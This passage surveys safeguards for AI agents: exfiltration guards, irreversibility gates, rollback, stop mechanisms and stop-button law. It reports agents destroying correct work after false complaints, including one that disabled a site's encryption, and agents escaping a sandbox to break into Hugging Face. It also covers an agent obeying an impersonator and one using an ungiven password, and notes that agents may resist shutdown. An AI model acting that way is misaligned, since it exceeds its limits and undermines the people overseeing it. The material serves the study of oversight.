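The session guard tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats each later action that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved every destination. Opening a web page is one such action, because the address the agent requests can carry stolen information to an attacker.

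The guard pauses the eleven additional attack actions only because of that treatment of web pages. If opening a page counts as ordinary reading, the guard pauses 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, but in 18 of them Waghmare and Sufi could not link the success to a particular action, so pausing 29 out of 29 actions does not mean that the guard stops every attack.

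The guard pauses eleven more attack actions than the simpler rule, which is well worth nine more approval requests. But it does not reduce interruptions, which average about 1.6 per harmless task under either rule. A pause helps only if the person then refuses the action. If reviewers refused as often as the people who had to approve every action in Yan's experiment, they would stop about 17 of the 29 attack actions with the guard and about 11 with the simpler rule.

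An operator could avoid tiring people by having the software refuse irreversible actions outright. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that does this. The gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action and scores the sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. It blocks actions with low scores.

In simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, the gate improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, perhaps because the gate blocked some of their mistakes, but the best-performing model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Task scores do not measure prevented harm, but a customer who wants to cancel a booking needs someone to authorise it rather than an automatic refusal.

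### Undoing a change without losing later work

Restoring an earlier version can also destroy good work. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the first paragraph of a shared document at nine, a colleague corrects the third paragraph at ten, and the owner discovers the agent's mistake at eleven. Restoring the copy from before nine removes both the agent's change and the colleague's correction. Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation on small text files, and restoring the whole file erased the later work every time.

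A three-way merge is safer because it compares the original copy, the agent's version and the current version, and reverses only what the agent changed. This worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged, so a person would have to decide.

Undoing an agent's change to a database or code can also erase someone else's work. In one test, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state, so a simple comparison would have reported success, but the new row was gone. In another test, a Git command meant to undo the agent's change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

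These tests used made-up files and a few chosen situations, so they do not measure how often such losses occur. They do show that the recoverable share can shrink over time as more people build on a mistaken change. An operator who relies on reviewing changes afterward should therefore check shared files soon after the agent changes them.

### Agents that undo correct work

Agents sometimes do harm by trying to fix work that doesn't need fixing. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) studied how agents respond to false complaints about work they had done correctly. In one of its 365 tasks, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent can see that the certificate was approved and that no replacement exists, but the information needed to check the manager's claim is on another company's system. The agent should leave the certificate in place and ask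 for that information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged these constraints but still removed the certificate and disabled the site's encrypted connections.

Agents damaged correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60% of runs (MiniMax-M2.7). Stronger models often found evidence supporting the existing work and then acted against it, so better reasoning alone may not prevent this damage.

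Mao and colleagues tested safeguards on two of the models. Without them, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A gate blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited new evidence that others could check or a user confirmed the action again. This reduced the rate to 11.9%. A version that blocked such actions only when the agent already seemed to be giving in to a false complaint reduced it to 10.8%.

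A written instruction to require such evidence did almost as well, at 13.2%. The gate still has an advantage, because software outside the model enforces it even if the model ignores its instructions. But every complaint in the study was false, so the results do not show how often the gate would hold up a needed correction, which would count as a wrongful veto in the checkpoint model.

### Four kinds of stop

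A gate blocks individual actions, but sometimes people need to halt the whole system. Perez (2026), a law professor, argues in *The Law of Stop* that a button is not enough and that the law must also settle who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts. Perez compares four kinds of stop.

| Kind of stop | Example | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
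| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | Somebody has to press the button |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Trained operators | An abrupt halt can cause a leak or explosion |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers, drivers and controllers | Halting one train affects the others |
| Distributed | AI agents | Developers, the companies that use the agents and infrastructure operators, each in part | Halting one part may leave the rest running |

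People may not press a stop button even when it is marked. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes riders walked past without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence that the campaign helped, but reminders take little effort. Trained people also hesitate. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so.

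Stopping software halfway can be dangerous, as can stopping a chemical plant halfway through a process. When Grigorev cancelled Terraform's first run, it had created some duplicate servers, and the attempt to clean them up destroyed the course platform. A safer stop would have included a list of what the program had changed.

An incident in July 2026 shows why distributed agents can be hard to stop. During an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and reached the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could only protect its own systems, because OpenAI controlled the agents and had not connected them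 to the attack.

A stop can also affect too many people. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to one of them did not return until 1 July.

The ability to stop an agent should also be restricted. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him administrator rights.

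A capable agent may also try to prevent people from stopping it, a possibility modeled in the off-switch game. Perez therefore argues that a stop should rely on controls the agent cannot change. A model only produces a request, such as one to send an email, and a conventional program carries it out. Revoking that program's passwords or cutting its connection stops the agent whatever the model produces. But the operator has to know about every password the agent can use, and the PocketOS agent found one that nobody had given it for the task.

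### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

Perez also examined how often people had stopped AI systems that were causing harm, using some 1,400 cases from the public AI Incident Database. Two language models from different companies independently coded each case under rules set in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases that Perez kept, no one stopped the system.

Where the harm could have been stopped, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but no one had clear authority to use it. With agents, and with physical harm from vehicles and robots, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. A new law could grant authority fairly directly, but engineers would first have to build the missing means of stopping a robot or an agent.

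Stops were more common for systems with more autonomy, possibly because a malfunctioning robot keeps moving where people can see it, while a deepfake may do most of its harm before anyone objects.

The 80% figure includes cases in which no stop was feasible or nobody tried, so it is not the failure rate of attempts to stop AI systems. Because the database collects reports of harmful incidents, it probably underrepresents cases in which an operator halted a system before it did any harm.

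The coding also has weaknesses. Using models from two companies guards against the quirks of one, but if a report leaves out that somebody switched the system off, both models will probably code the case wrongly. Deciding whether anyone could have stopped a system is also more speculative than recording whether anyone did. The broad difference between missing authority and missing technology is plausible, but the exact proportions are less certain.

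### Stop buttons in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the two-person rule, also requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system have a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Lawmakers have postponed both requirements for biometric systems.

Perez objects that the Act requires the stop button but hardly regulates its use. It does not specify who may order a halt, what counts as a safe state or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Switching off a program that only gives advice may be safe enough, but an agent halfway through moving a database may need to finish the move or reverse it before stopping. Another article requires companies that use high-risk systems to suspend them when they have reason to suspect certain risks, but does not specify when they may resume using them.

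The Act still goes further than most rules. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may resume. No American rule written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

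Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where stopping it is possible, and an emergency public power over the infrastructure it runs on. The June order to Anthropic is a reason for caution about such a power, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding and the company disputed that the danger justified the order. However, a regulator can usually let a company restore access to a model, so it might reasonably order a stop first and justify it within days. European police are already allowed to start some urgent facial recognition on similar terms.

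Perez also wants preparations for stops that fail or come too late, because halting an agent does not undo the damage it has done. In one of his scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Switching off the agent takes a moment, but the plants need days to recover, so the country also needs a water reserve.
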